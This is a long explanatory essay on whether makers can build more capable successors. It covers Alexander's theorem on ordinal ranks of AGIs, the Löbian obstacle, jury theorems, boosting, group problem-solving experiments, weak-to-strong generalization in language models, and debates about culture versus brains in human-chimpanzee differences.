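A closed lineage can't discover facts that its first program doesn't imply. It might become far better at mathematics than its makers, but it could never learn the height of a mountain that nobody had told it about.

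### Alexander's theorem

The limit in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) concerns what a maker knows about its successor. Alexander considers idealised artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can attempt any reasonable, well-defined task. He calls an AGI "truthful" if everything it knows is true, and he assumes that it also knows whatever follows logically from what it knows.

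He ranks these agents with ordinals, numbers that extend the counting order beyond the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on without end. Counting down from any ordinal ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a particular whole number, perhaps a billion, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

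Alexander connects ordinals with programs that write programs. A program counts as a notation for an ordinal if everything it prints is also such a notation. Its value is the smallest ordinal larger than the values of everything it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on forever | ω |
| P_ω+1 | P_ω | ω + 1 |

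An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than the values of all the programs it knows to be ordinal notations. So an agent ranks higher if it can recognise notations for larger ordinals.

Now suppose that a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. X can use the code to write a program, P, that prints every notation Y would list if told to list them forever. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list really is a notation, and therefore that P is one too. P has a larger value than anything on Y's list, so X knows a notation that Y doesn't, and ranks higher. X can work this out by reasoning about Y's code, without running it.

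If every agent in a chain creates the next in this way, their ranks keep falling. Ordinals can't fall forever, so the chain must end. The result still holds when the child is made partly at random. If X knows that its child will be truthful whichever version appears, every possible version ranks below X.

An agent that prints an exact copy of itself seems to be a counterexample, since the copy has the same rank. Alexander answers that a truthful agent of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it can't know that the copy it makes is truthful. This limit follows from versions of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

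The theorem also sets no fixed limit on how many generations the chain can last. An agent of rank ω + 1 could have a child of rank ω, whose own child might have any finite rank, such as a trillion. Alexander compares the chain to a mathematical game in which a hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off. The hydra seems to be winning but always dies in the end, though the game, like a chain of successors, can last unimaginably long.

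### The escape by several parents

Alexander's proof requires a single maker who knows all the code. Suppose X and X′ each write part of Y and keep their part secret. If they trust each other, both may have good reason to trust Y. But neither can write the program P, so Y need not rank below either of them.

He named the result after the Knight-Darwin law, a principle in biology named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin. It says that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without an occasional cross with another individual. Darwin and his contemporaries had noticed that even plants that seem to fertilise only themselves occasionally cross, for instance if a storm damages the part of a flower that normally keeps its pollen in. Taylor also lists joint parenthood as a separate route to more complex offspring, with examples such as bacteria that pick up genes from other bacteria.

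But the parents need separate origins. If one agent, X₀, created both X and X′, and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from those of X and X′, then Y still ranks below X₀. Having several parents only removes the reason Y must rank lower, without giving them a method for making Y rank higher.

Secrecy helps here only because it keeps each parent ignorant, and a single maker can be ignorant too. Engineers who train a neural network can read every number in it, but they can't show that everything it outputs is true, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also seems not to apply to a child that learns from the world after leaving its maker, because the proof assumes the child lists notations without any outside input.

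### Does the ranking measure capability?

Alexander argues that his scale measures something real, because an agent needs new ideas to name much larger ordinals than before, and repeating an old technique gains little. No agent can reach the top of the scale, so the scale never stops distinguishing between very able agents. But he doesn't claim that it is the only true measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. An agent could be good at solving problems and poor at naming ordinals. He also allows that a child could be faster than its parent and appear better at solving problems, even though it ranks lower.

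The proof gives a stronger reason for doubt. X outranks Y in the way that a child wins a contest to name the biggest number by saying "whatever you say, plus one". X doesn't need to understand the notations on Y's list or be able to find them without Y's code. Similarly, a mediocre mathematician who has the code of a brilliant theorem-prover, and knows for certain that it is truthful, can outrank it on this scale without being able to follow its proofs. But the machine would be more capable on almost any range of tasks that people care about.

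The difficult assumption is that the mathematician knows the machine is truthful. Alexander defines this knowledge but doesn't explain how a maker could get it, and related work on formal proof suggests that getting it is very hard.

### When a maker demands proof

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, described the problem using an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. The agent is trying to build a successor that follows the same rule and can handle situations the agent can't foresee. Because it can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

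A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such a guarantee hard to get. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. So a consistent system can give this guarantee only for statements it can prove anyway. If it gave the guarantee for every statement, it could prove that 0 equals 1. A maker that uses the same system as its successor would need the guarantee for every statement, so it can't prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. *Tiling Agents*, a page on the forum LessWrong, calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it can build successors with the same goals and standards, like identical tiles laid in a row.

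The maker can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system. Start with ordinary arithmetic, add the assumption that arithmetic is sound, then the assumption that this larger system is sound, and continue for a hundred layers. An agent with all hundred layers can vouch for a successor with 99, which can vouch for one with 98, and so on. Each generation gives up one assumption, much as each of Alexander's agents drops in rank. (Some mathematical constructions do have endlessly descending chains of theories, but Alexander says they work only in weaker languages than the ones his agents understand.)

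A successor with weaker axioms isn't necessarily less capable. Two programs could use different axioms and still agree about every bridge, chess position and tax return they check. If the one with the weaker axioms finds proofs a thousand times faster, it will be more useful. However, the lineage loses the ability to verify its later members.

Real agents have limited memory and can search only for proofs up to some length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with such limits, so the limits alone don't avoid the problem. He also showed that programs able to read each other's code can use this kind of reasoning to cooperate.

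Another response is to stop demanding proof. A patient can sensibly trust a surgeon without proving that the surgeon never makes mistakes, and an agent could build a successor because it expects the successor's choices to turn out better than its own. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. On their account, the obstacle applies to makers who insist on proof, not to all makers.

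### Building a successor without proving things about it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing to search for another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that practical self-improving systems have given up such guarantees. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's design but evaluates changes to its code on benchmarks.

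Zhang and colleagues also propose a new version of von Neumann's threshold, conjecturing that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own workings from an internal description. They prove that if a self-contained program can compute any possible change to its own code, it must contain such a description and something that reads it. But this follows partly from how they define the ability. They treat even a one-line change as producing the whole program again, although an ordinary text editor can replace one line without reproducing the rest. Under their definition, a program that can make every change can therefore print itself.

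They also assume that nobody gives the system its own code, but an engineer can do that by giving it access to a file. They place blind mutation below the threshold, whereas von Neumann used random changes to D to show how machines above the threshold could become more complicated. So their theorem doesn't establish a threshold for building more capable successors. People have already built machines that outperform humans at particular tasks without a complete description of the human brain.

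Another of their theorems, more relevant to makers of every kind, is that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour meets a given standard of performance. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. A maker can still recognise an improvement in a particular program. Samuel could tell by losing to his checkers program that it had become better than he was, although those games couldn't prove that it would play well in positions that neither of them had met.

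## What many weaker minds can do together

Alexander's theorem does not apply when several makers each know only part of their successor, but it doesn't show them how to make a better one. One way is to combine the judgements of many people of limited ability. How well this works depends mostly on how their mistakes are related and whether the others can tell when one of them is right.

### Voting and shared mistakes

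In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

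Suppose each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the share of correct votes typically strays from 55 per cent by about five points, so it drops below half in roughly one case in six. With 1,001 voters, it typically strays by only 1.6 points.

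The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are wrong slightly more often than right. If each of the 101 voters is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Real voters' errors are rarely independent, even when they vote in secret and never meet, because they read the same reports and learned the same concepts. In every row of this table, each voter is right 55 per cent of the time:

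| How the voters' errors are related | 101 voters: majority right | 1,001 voters: majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 99.9% |
| Shared evidence misleads them in 40% of cases | 60% | 60% |
| Each has a 20% chance of copying one leader | 59% | 55% |

For the second row, suppose that each voter is right 75 per cent of the time when the evidence points the right way and 25 per cent of the time when it misleads. The majority vote then nearly always follows the evidence, so it is right in the 60 per cent of cases where the evidence is good. The 101 voters do about as well as five to seven independent voters would, and a million would do no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no group, however large, can do better than the facts available to it allow.

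In the third row, the larger group does worse. The leader is also right 55 per cent of the time, and the independent votes can overrule a mistaken leader only if they happen to go strongly against the leader, which is less likely in a big group. A group of about thirty voters does best and is right about 62 per cent of the time. Albert Kao and Iain Couzin, who study collective behaviour in animals, found a similar peak. In PsyPost's *smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making*, Couzin explained that when a group gets too large, the information its members have in common comes to dominate its decisions.

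According to Science News, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that groups of two or three often do well by following their most confident member, but only if what most people believe about the question is true. When that belief is false, the most confident member tends to be wrong.

Unequal ability also matters. If an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time takes a majority vote with two assistants who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. The group would do better to weight the votes, but to do that it has to know who the expert is. For independent voters, the best weight is the logarithm of each voter's odds of being right, which gives the expert 1.39 and each assistant 0.41. It would then take four assistants, all agreeing, to overrule the expert.

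### Boosting

In 1988, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether weak learning programs could always be turned into strong ones. A weak learner finds rules that classify examples only slightly better than guessing. A strong learner can make its error as small as anyone likes, given enough examples and time.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a weak learner can be turned into a strong one by changing which examples it sees. Kearns had argued convincingly that running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote won't work in general. A learner that sees the same kind of examples each time can keep making the same mistakes.

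His method runs the learner three times, producing a rule each time. The first run uses ordinary examples. The second uses a selection on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so the learner can beat chance only by finding something the first rule missed. The third uses only examples on which the first two rules disagree. The method then takes the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has an error of at most *a* on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³.

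That is exactly the error of three independent voters, so the filtering has the same effect as the independence Condorcet had to assume. Treating each trio as a single voter in a larger trio reduces the error further. An error of 40 per cent falls to 35 per cent after one level, 28 after two, 20 after three and about a quarter of one per cent after six, when the vote combines up to 729 rules.

In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a more practical version called AdaBoost. Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, uses spam filtering as an example. Finding one excellent rule for spotting spam is hard, but finding a crude one, such as "if it contains 'buy now', it is spam", is easy. AdaBoost collects crude rules as follows:

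1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Have the learner find a rule that beats chance on the weighted examples, and call the weighted share it gets wrong ε.
3. Give this rule a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate rules count for more.
4. Raise the weights of the examples the rule got wrong, lower the others, and return to step 2.

Suppose the "buy now" rule misclassifies three emails out of ten, so its error is 0.3 and its vote is about 0.42. AdaBoost then raises the weight of each misclassified email from a tenth to a sixth and lowers each of the others to a fourteenth. The three mistakes now carry half the total weight, so the "buy now" rule does no better than a coin toss on the new weights, and the learner has to find a different rule.

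If every rule's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, where γ is the edge, then after *T* rounds the combined vote misclassifies at most a share exp(−2γ²*T*) of the training examples. With an edge of 0.05, each rule's weighted accuracy is at least 55 per cent, and the bound, exp(−0.005*T*), falls below one per cent after about 920 rounds. An edge of 0.1 would need about 230, because doubling the edge divides the number of rounds by four. The same formula limits how often a majority of *T* independent voters with that edge can be wrong.

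Rules that do well on training examples are useful only if they also work on new ones. In an experiment on recognising letters, a single decision tree misclassified 13.8 per cent of new examples. A plain vote of 1,000 trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, misclassified 6.6 per cent, and boosted trees 3.1 per cent. Boosting can fit the training data too closely if it runs for too long, but Schapire reports that it often doesn't, even after thousands of rounds.

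Boosting requires a learner that does better than guessing however the examples are reweighted, including when most of the weight is on the ones it finds hardest. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of problems that a program can learn weakly but not strongly when examples come from one fixed, uniform distribution. Schapire's theorem also implies that if no program can learn some class of concepts to 99.9 per cent accuracy, then for some selection of examples no program can do even slightly better than guessing. So a learner that meets the requirement is not weak in the ordinary sense, because it can already find a useful rule for every part of the problem, though not all at once.

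The other requirement is a correct label for each training example. AdaBoost uses these labels to identify which examples each rule got wrong, and if a label is mistaken, it gives that example more and more weight. People could use boosting to build a classifier more accurate than any rule they could write, but only if they can obtain the correct answers for the training examples.

### Problems that need one person to see the answer

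For some problems, a group needs only one member to find the answer. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) showed that if each person has a chance *p* of solving such a problem alone, a group of *k* people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem will solve it 65 per cent of the time, and 22 such people will solve it 90 per cent of the time. If the ten had to decide by majority vote, they would be right about once in 7,000 attempts. The formula assumes that "truth wins", meaning that the others accept the right answer when somebody shows it to them. This depends on recognising a good answer, which is easy for a riddle and hard for an economic policy. If each person's chance, *p*, is zero, the formula gives zero for a group of any size.

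Lorge and Solomon tested the formula on an experiment that the psychologist Marjorie Shaw had run about twenty years earlier. She gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two involve ferrying people across a river under restrictions. The third, the Tower of Hanoi, involves moving a stack of discs without putting a larger one on a smaller one.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups | Formula's prediction for groups |
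|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

Shaw thought that the groups did better because their members corrected each other. But the formula, which assumes no helpful discussion, comes close to the results for the first and third puzzles. Only the missionaries puzzle clearly contradicts it, since three groups solved it and none of the 21 individuals did. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would not be very surprising for all 21 individuals to fail if their true success rate were as high as 13 per cent, and at that rate about 43 per cent of the groups would have succeeded.

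Lorge and Solomon's second model explains how a group could solve a problem that no member could solve alone. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and half of all people can do only the first while the other half can do only the second. Nobody can solve it alone, but a random group of four will include both kinds of people seven times out of eight. So a thousand people who would each fail alone can still succeed together if somebody can do each stage and they can tell when a stage is finished, but they will fail if there is even one stage that nobody can do.

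### Groups that beat their best member

A fair test of whether working together helps compares a group of *k* people with the best of *k* people working separately. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues did this in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Participants tried to work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right.

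Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and proposed more complex equations. But groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American reported that pairs did only as well as two people working apart. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same advantage for groups of three on similar puzzles, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum.

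These puzzles suit groups because a member who makes progress can usually prove it. If A + B is the two-digit number CD, then C has to be 1, since two single digits can't add up to 20. If only one member notices this, the other two will agree as soon as they hear it.

Groups do less well when nobody can prove the right answer. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with four people working alone on finding a hidden rule from examples. The groups were only as good as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, but as good as the best at rejecting rules that the examples had ruled out. This is probably because one counterexample can refute a rule, while several rules may fit all the examples so far, in which case a member with the correct rule can't show the others that it is better than theirs.

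### Splitting a question into parts

A group can try to answer a question that is too hard for any one member by dividing it into parts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes experiments on Fermi estimation, which breaks an unfamiliar quantity into others that are easier to guess. To estimate the number of piano tuners in a city, for example, one might estimate the population, the share of homes with a piano and how often a piano needs tuning. The researchers taught this method to half the groups and told the other half to begin by sharing their numerical guesses.

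The groups that divided the problem made errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller. If the results were normally distributed, the average group using the method would beat about 60 per cent of the others. People who used the method on their own didn't benefit in the same way. But every member of these groups saw the whole question, so the experiment doesn't show that people can answer a question that none of them sees in full.

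Ought, a research non-profit, tested the harder version in 2020 and called it factored cognition. Its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Together, the participants could identify some bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often needs an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

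Errors also accumulate when every step has to be right. If people judge each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, they will get all twenty steps of an argument right only 36 per cent of the time. Having several people judge each step would help, provided they don't all misread it in the same way. Someone still has to divide the question correctly, which may require understanding the whole question.

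### Weak teachers and strong students

A weaker group might also train something that already has more potential than it has. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this with language models to study how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves. They used a small model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. Both had already gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

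The researchers trained the small model (the teacher) on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong. They trained the large model (the student) on those labels alone. They also trained the large model separately on correct answers to find its ceiling. Then they measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling the student closed. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has closed half the gap.

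The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

- **Language tasks:** On 22 sets of questions about matters such as common sense and ethics, a model of the GPT-4 family with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap. In the most extreme pairing, a change to the training raised the figure from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's.
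- **Chess puzzles:** With the weakest teachers, students closed almost none of the gap. With teachers closer to their own level, they closed more than 40 per cent.
- **Predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer:** Students usually closed only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20.

The training rewarded students for giving their teacher's answers, so it is surprising that they improved on their teachers at all. They did so because they didn't copy their teachers completely. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a student would become a copy of its teacher. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did. When the gap between student and teacher was wide, further training often made the student worse, as it began to learn the mistakes too.

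Later theory explains which mistakes a student can avoid. Suppose a teacher mislabels a fifth of all film reviews at random. The mistakes have no pattern, so the simplest rule that roughly fits the labels is the correct one. But if the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn to make the same mistake just as easily. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a simplified kind of network, that when a teacher's errors come mostly from random variation, a student can always be made to improve faster than the teacher as the amount of data grows.

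The improvement can be large in favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes an idealised case in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. This is as good as a known general limit allows. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

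A student may not need to be larger than its teacher to outperform it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that a student with the same capacity and training method as its teacher can benefit from seeing only a limited number of the teacher's labels, because it then has too little information to reproduce the teacher exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training the student for too long, so that it doesn't copy the teacher too closely. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data is plentiful, a student may correct its teacher's labels early on and then get worse.

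### Where the student's ability comes from

Burns and colleagues thought the weak teacher's job was to "elicit what the strong model already knows", and didn't claim that it gave the student new abilities. A person with poor French could do something similar by showing a bilingual friend five clumsy translations. The friend would see that the task was to translate into French, and would write better translations than the examples. For the largest models in the experiment, five correct examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training, which suggests that the models already had much of the ability.

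Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report a more striking example of the same effect in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to estimate, from a teacher's internal activity, whether each of its answers was right, and then trained students on only the most trusted answers. On general-knowledge questions, the teacher scored 43.1 per cent, and the largest student from the same model family scored 73.8 per cent before this training. The student scored 74.7 per cent after training on the teacher's unfiltered answers, 80.9 after training on the filtered ones, and 81.2 after training on correct answers.

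In mathematics, the teacher solved about 4 per cent of problems from a difficult competition, and the student solved 19 per cent before training. The student solved 26.6 per cent after training on the teacher's filtered answers to other problems, and 27.4 per cent after training on its own filtered answers instead. The weaker teacher's answers were therefore almost as useful as the student's own, which would be hard to explain if the teacher were supplying the mathematical ability.

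The chess results from the same experiments are harder to interpret. Under the test conditions, no model solved any puzzles before training, so it isn't clear how much the training drew out existing ability and how much it taught new skills. The filter also needs some correct answers, although they can come from easier problems.

A smaller teacher can be more capable than its student. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model trained with a small teacher specialised in mathematics, and its score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 56.5 per cent. The student overtook the teacher, which scored 51.8 per cent, but it had started well behind. The training may therefore have given the student new abilities as well as drawing out those it already had.

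Teachers and students can also form a chain in which each model trains the next. Burns and colleagues found that chess students did better when the labels passed through two intermediate-sized models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that gains build up along such chains when each teacher's answers are filtered. But every step needs another pretrained model, often a larger one, which somebody has to build separately.

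Most of a student model's ability comes from pretraining on text written by huge numbers of people, most of whom knew less overall than the model does. In that sense weaker minds did help to make a stronger one, but through their writing rather than the labels. Burns and colleagues warned that pretraining could also make their results look too good, because their models had already seen many examples of people doing similar tasks well. No text shows a model how to do something that no person can do, so it may be harder for a weak teacher to draw out such abilities.

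### Which tasks pool

Voting works best when people have separate evidence about the same question, as when several doctors run independent tests on one patient. It fails when the voters share a false theory. If a thousand medieval physicians had voted on the cause of plague, a large majority would have blamed bad air, and consulting a thousand more would have made little difference.

Searching works for problems with answers that anyone can check, such as breaking a code, proving a theorem or finding a fault in a machine. Adding even very unreliable people helps with these, and it doesn't matter if most of them make the same mistake, as long as somebody doesn't. Dividing the work helps with large jobs whose parts people can do and check separately. It helps much less with a design in which every part affects the others, or with a problem that needs an idea nobody in the group has or can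 work out. People who learn over generations may eventually find that idea, but by changing what each person knows, not by adding more people who know the same things.

The difference matters for groups of machines too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, name large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to systems more capable than large human organisations. They calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, each copy of an AI system that can run today could be replaced by more copies than there are people. If each attempt at a proof has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one of a million attempts will almost certainly succeed. But if the copies all learned the same mistake from the same training data, nearly all of them will vote for it.

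## Chimpanzees, culture and the case that brains alone add little

People who expect machines to become far more capable than humans often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans share most of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet humans have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees are endangered. If a modest improvement in the brain made that much difference, a similar improvement on the human brain might put a successor as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

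The argument assumes that the better brain produced the difference. If most of it came from knowledge that people built up over thousands of years, a better brain might add much less.

### A step from none to some

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the comparison is misleading. He says individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in their ability to learn language, their strong inclination to learn from each other, and their greater cooperation within groups. These traits eventually led to technology that each generation improves and a symbolic language that can express science. Chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and says they can't be repeated. For example, biology can go from having no theory of evolution to having one only once.

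He also points out that most of this happened long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as we do, but there was no physics for them to learn. Their descendants became far more capable with much the same brains.

Other evidence shows that culture isn't enough either. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and she never learned to speak. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say about four words after years of training in a human home. Later chimpanzees learned many more hand signs, but none learned science.

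| | Little accumulated knowledge | Modern knowledge all around |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzee brain** | Simple tools of sticks and stones | A few words, or some signs |
| **Human brain** | Stone tools, fire and speech | Science and spacecraft |

Most of the gain appears only when both the brain and the knowledge are present, so that part can't be divided into a share from each. For a successor, the useful question is how much a better brain would add when the knowledge is already there. The table doesn't show this, because it has no row for a brain better than ours.

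Vinding is right that the first technology can only be invented once, but later steps can still be bigger. People first used outside energy when they learned to control fire, yet nearly all of the hundreds of quintillions of joules that humanity now uses each year came from what he calls "merely quantitative" growth since then. There may also be zero-to-one steps that humans haven't taken. For instance, a program can copy everything it has learned into another program, which people can't do with a child's brain.

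Vinding also doubts that a successor would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that minds capable of abstract thought can understand the general nature of other minds, and the writer Ramez Naam, who notes that the laws of physics would limit even a computer built around a star. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Similarly, we might know the physical limits on a successor and still not recognise its plans.

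But a person from 1517, unlike a chimpanzee, could have learned the physics. The example also supports Vinding in one respect, since culture opened the gap between people then and now in five centuries without better brains.

### How wide is the human range?

People who make the chimpanzee argument often use a scale on which chimpanzees score 60, a village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, and machines eventually score many hundreds. Vinding uses chess to question this scale. On the standard rating system, a beginner scores about 300, Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers needed about four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov.

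Chess has a ceiling, though, because the rules limit what even perfect play can achieve. There may be far more room to surpass the best humans at designing medicines or computer chips. AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play also showed that a system can cross a wide range of ability quickly.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the single scale of intelligence, as Tooby does. An AI system may have outstanding general intelligence and still sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that the system can do much else. Most people don't think of the gap between humans and chimpanzees as uneven in this way.

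### Improving a wheel without understanding it

If culture explains much of human success, groups should be able to make better tools without becoming cleverer. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with students in Lille, who tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, allowing 20,736 designs. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two designs and the speeds of those designs to the next student in the chain.

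The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, and the fastest possible wheel reached about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved with the wheels.

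In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass is, and many students inherited a theory that covered only one of these. Those students understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed what they tried.

Other researchers repeated the experiment and disagreed about what it showed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon, reports that understanding increased as the wheel improved. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, by Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), describes a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speed was unrelated to scores on the test with pairs of wheels, but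 the groups with faster wheels wrote better theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

These results leave it unclear whether better theories led to faster wheels or the other way round. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two experiments, with 900 people in all, that separate these possibilities. In one condition, the researchers assigned rewards to the settings at random, so there was no pattern to discover. Rewards still rose along the chains. In the second experiment, they rose by about a penny a generation with or without a pattern. People did better when there was one, but this advantage appeared early and didn't grow.

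So understanding helps but isn't always necessary. When there is no pattern, improvement comes from Ashby's kind of selection, in which people try settings and keep the ones that work. This is enough for a wheel with 20,736 versions, but a bow with 20 features and 12 settings for each would have nearly 4 × 10²¹. A group that learned nothing general from its trials could try almost none of them, so real bow-makers must reason a little or improve one feature at a time. Saral and colleagues mention interviews suggesting that Hadza bow-makers have only a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient.

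Understanding matters more when conditions change. People in South America learned to make poisonous manioc safe to eat by following steps whose purpose they didn't know. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that such copying works only while the situation stays the same. Someone who has to use different materials needs to know which steps matter. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment with baskets in which reasoning about cause and effect helped people make a simple tool for the first time. Working backwards from a finished object is much harder when its construction doesn't reveal how it works. Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of culture have concentrated on social skills and neglected people's ability to reason about tools.

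### Keeping a difficult method alive

No one in the Lille experiment made all 25 attempts alone, so it can't show that five people in turn do better than one persistent person. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, a study with 3,450 people. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order. When they compared two images, the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

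Many of them discovered selection sort, which compares the image in the first position with each of the others, then does the same for the second position, and so on. This always works and takes 15 comparisons. A better method, gnome sort, compares neighbours. When two images swap, the person moves the misplaced one back along the row until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off. Gnome sort sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to explain and remember.

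Twenty populations passed their methods down over 12 generations. In ten of them, people could see how well members of the previous generation had scored and choose whom to learn from. In the other ten, they couldn't see the scores.

| How people learned | Average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 |
| From others, scores hidden (generations 9 to 12) | 0.43 |
| From others, scores visible (generations 9 to 12) | 0.51 |

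Gnome sort became the main method in eight of the ten populations with visible scores. Where scores were hidden, the easier selection sort became the main method in nine of the ten. About 35 per cent of people who learned from a high scorer became high scorers, so each expert needed roughly three pupils to leave one equally good successor. Experts had more pupils when scores were visible.

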